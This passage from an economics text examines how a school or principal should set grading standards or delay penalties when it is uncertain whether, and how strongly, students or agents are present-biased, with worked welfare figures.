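Interacting biases are a practical problem for a teacher. If a present-biased student also underestimates how long an essay will take, correcting only the estimate may discourage him from starting at all. Bernheim and Taubinsky propose a separate remedy for each problem, which here might mean giving him an accurate estimate and a deadline. They admit that this can go wrong when one of the problems has no good remedy.

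This lack of knowledge is a good reason to choose rules that do little harm if the diagnosis is wrong. It isn't necessarily a reason to leave things alone, because a teacher has to set some deadline and a school has to report grades somehow.

### The price of a wrong diagnosis

In the grading example, a standard of 1.47 raises average welfare by about 0.006 if all students have β = 0.83. If they are unbiased and perceive their costs correctly, it lowers average welfare by 0.016. Imposing the standard therefore raises expected welfare only if the school is at least 73% sure that the students are biased.

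A school that is unsure what share of students' perceived costs is real can choose a lower standard. Students' behaviour depends on the costs they perceive, and their welfare is linear in that share, α, so the school can use the average of the values it considers possible. If it thinks 0.83 and 1 are equally likely, it should set a standard of about 1.20, which is the best one for α = 0.915.

| Minimum standard | Change in welfare if β = 0.83 | Change if there is no bias | Average if both are equally likely |
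|---|---|---|---|
| 1.20 | +0.0023 | −0.0013 | +0.0005 |
| 1.47 | +0.0058 | −0.0156 | −0.0049 |

Average welfare without any standard is between 0.75 and 0.88, so with this much doubt even the best standard is worth almost nothing.

The school may also be right that students are biased but wrong about how strongly. The standard of 1.47 does harm on average if β is above 0.88, and the corrected estimates for effort suggest that it is. However, the bias may be stronger when choices are certain to count.

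If we count both the students' advance preferences and their preferences on the day, as Bernheim and Rangel would, the verdict on 1.47 is mostly ambiguous. A few of the weakest students are worse off by both preferences, but for most of the students who have to work harder, the two preferences conflict.

If students are unbiased but each unit they learn is worth 0.20 to other people, then under the standard those people gain 0.022 per student and each student loses 0.016. The standard may be worthwhile, but the school couldn't honestly tell students that it was for their own good, and it would have a reason to compensate them. If the school receives the 0.022 instead, it gains at the students' expense.

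### When people differ in bias

The same calculation applies if half the class has β = 0.83 and the other half has no bias, provided the school can't tell them apart and the spread of revealed ability is the same in both halves. The best uniform standard is again about 1.20, but now some students are certain to lose. If two students would each learn 1 unit under full revelation, the biased one gains 0.017 from this standard and the unbiased one loses 0.020. The higher standard of 1.47 would raise average welfare only if at least 73% of the class were biased.

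The school can't identify the biased students from their results. O'Donoghue and Rabin warn against explaining differences in behaviour mainly by differences in bias. They think people smoke different amounts far more because of tastes, prices and peer pressure when young than because of differences in bias. Likewise, the student who learns least may find the subject hard. Letting students volunteer for a stricter rule may not identify the biased ones either, since gym members' demand for commitment had little to do with their bias.

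Penalties for delay can suit a mixed group better than a minimum amount of work. For the earlier task, which costs 9 on a good day and 12 on a bad one, a daily penalty just under 1.5 leads both unbiased agents and naive agents with β above about 0.75 to do the task on a good day and wait on a bad one. An unbiased agent pays up to 0.5 more than the delay costs, but he delays by only one day on average, and the principal can return the money through his fixed pay. Naive agents with a stronger bias would need a higher penalty, which would make unbiased agents work on bad days too.
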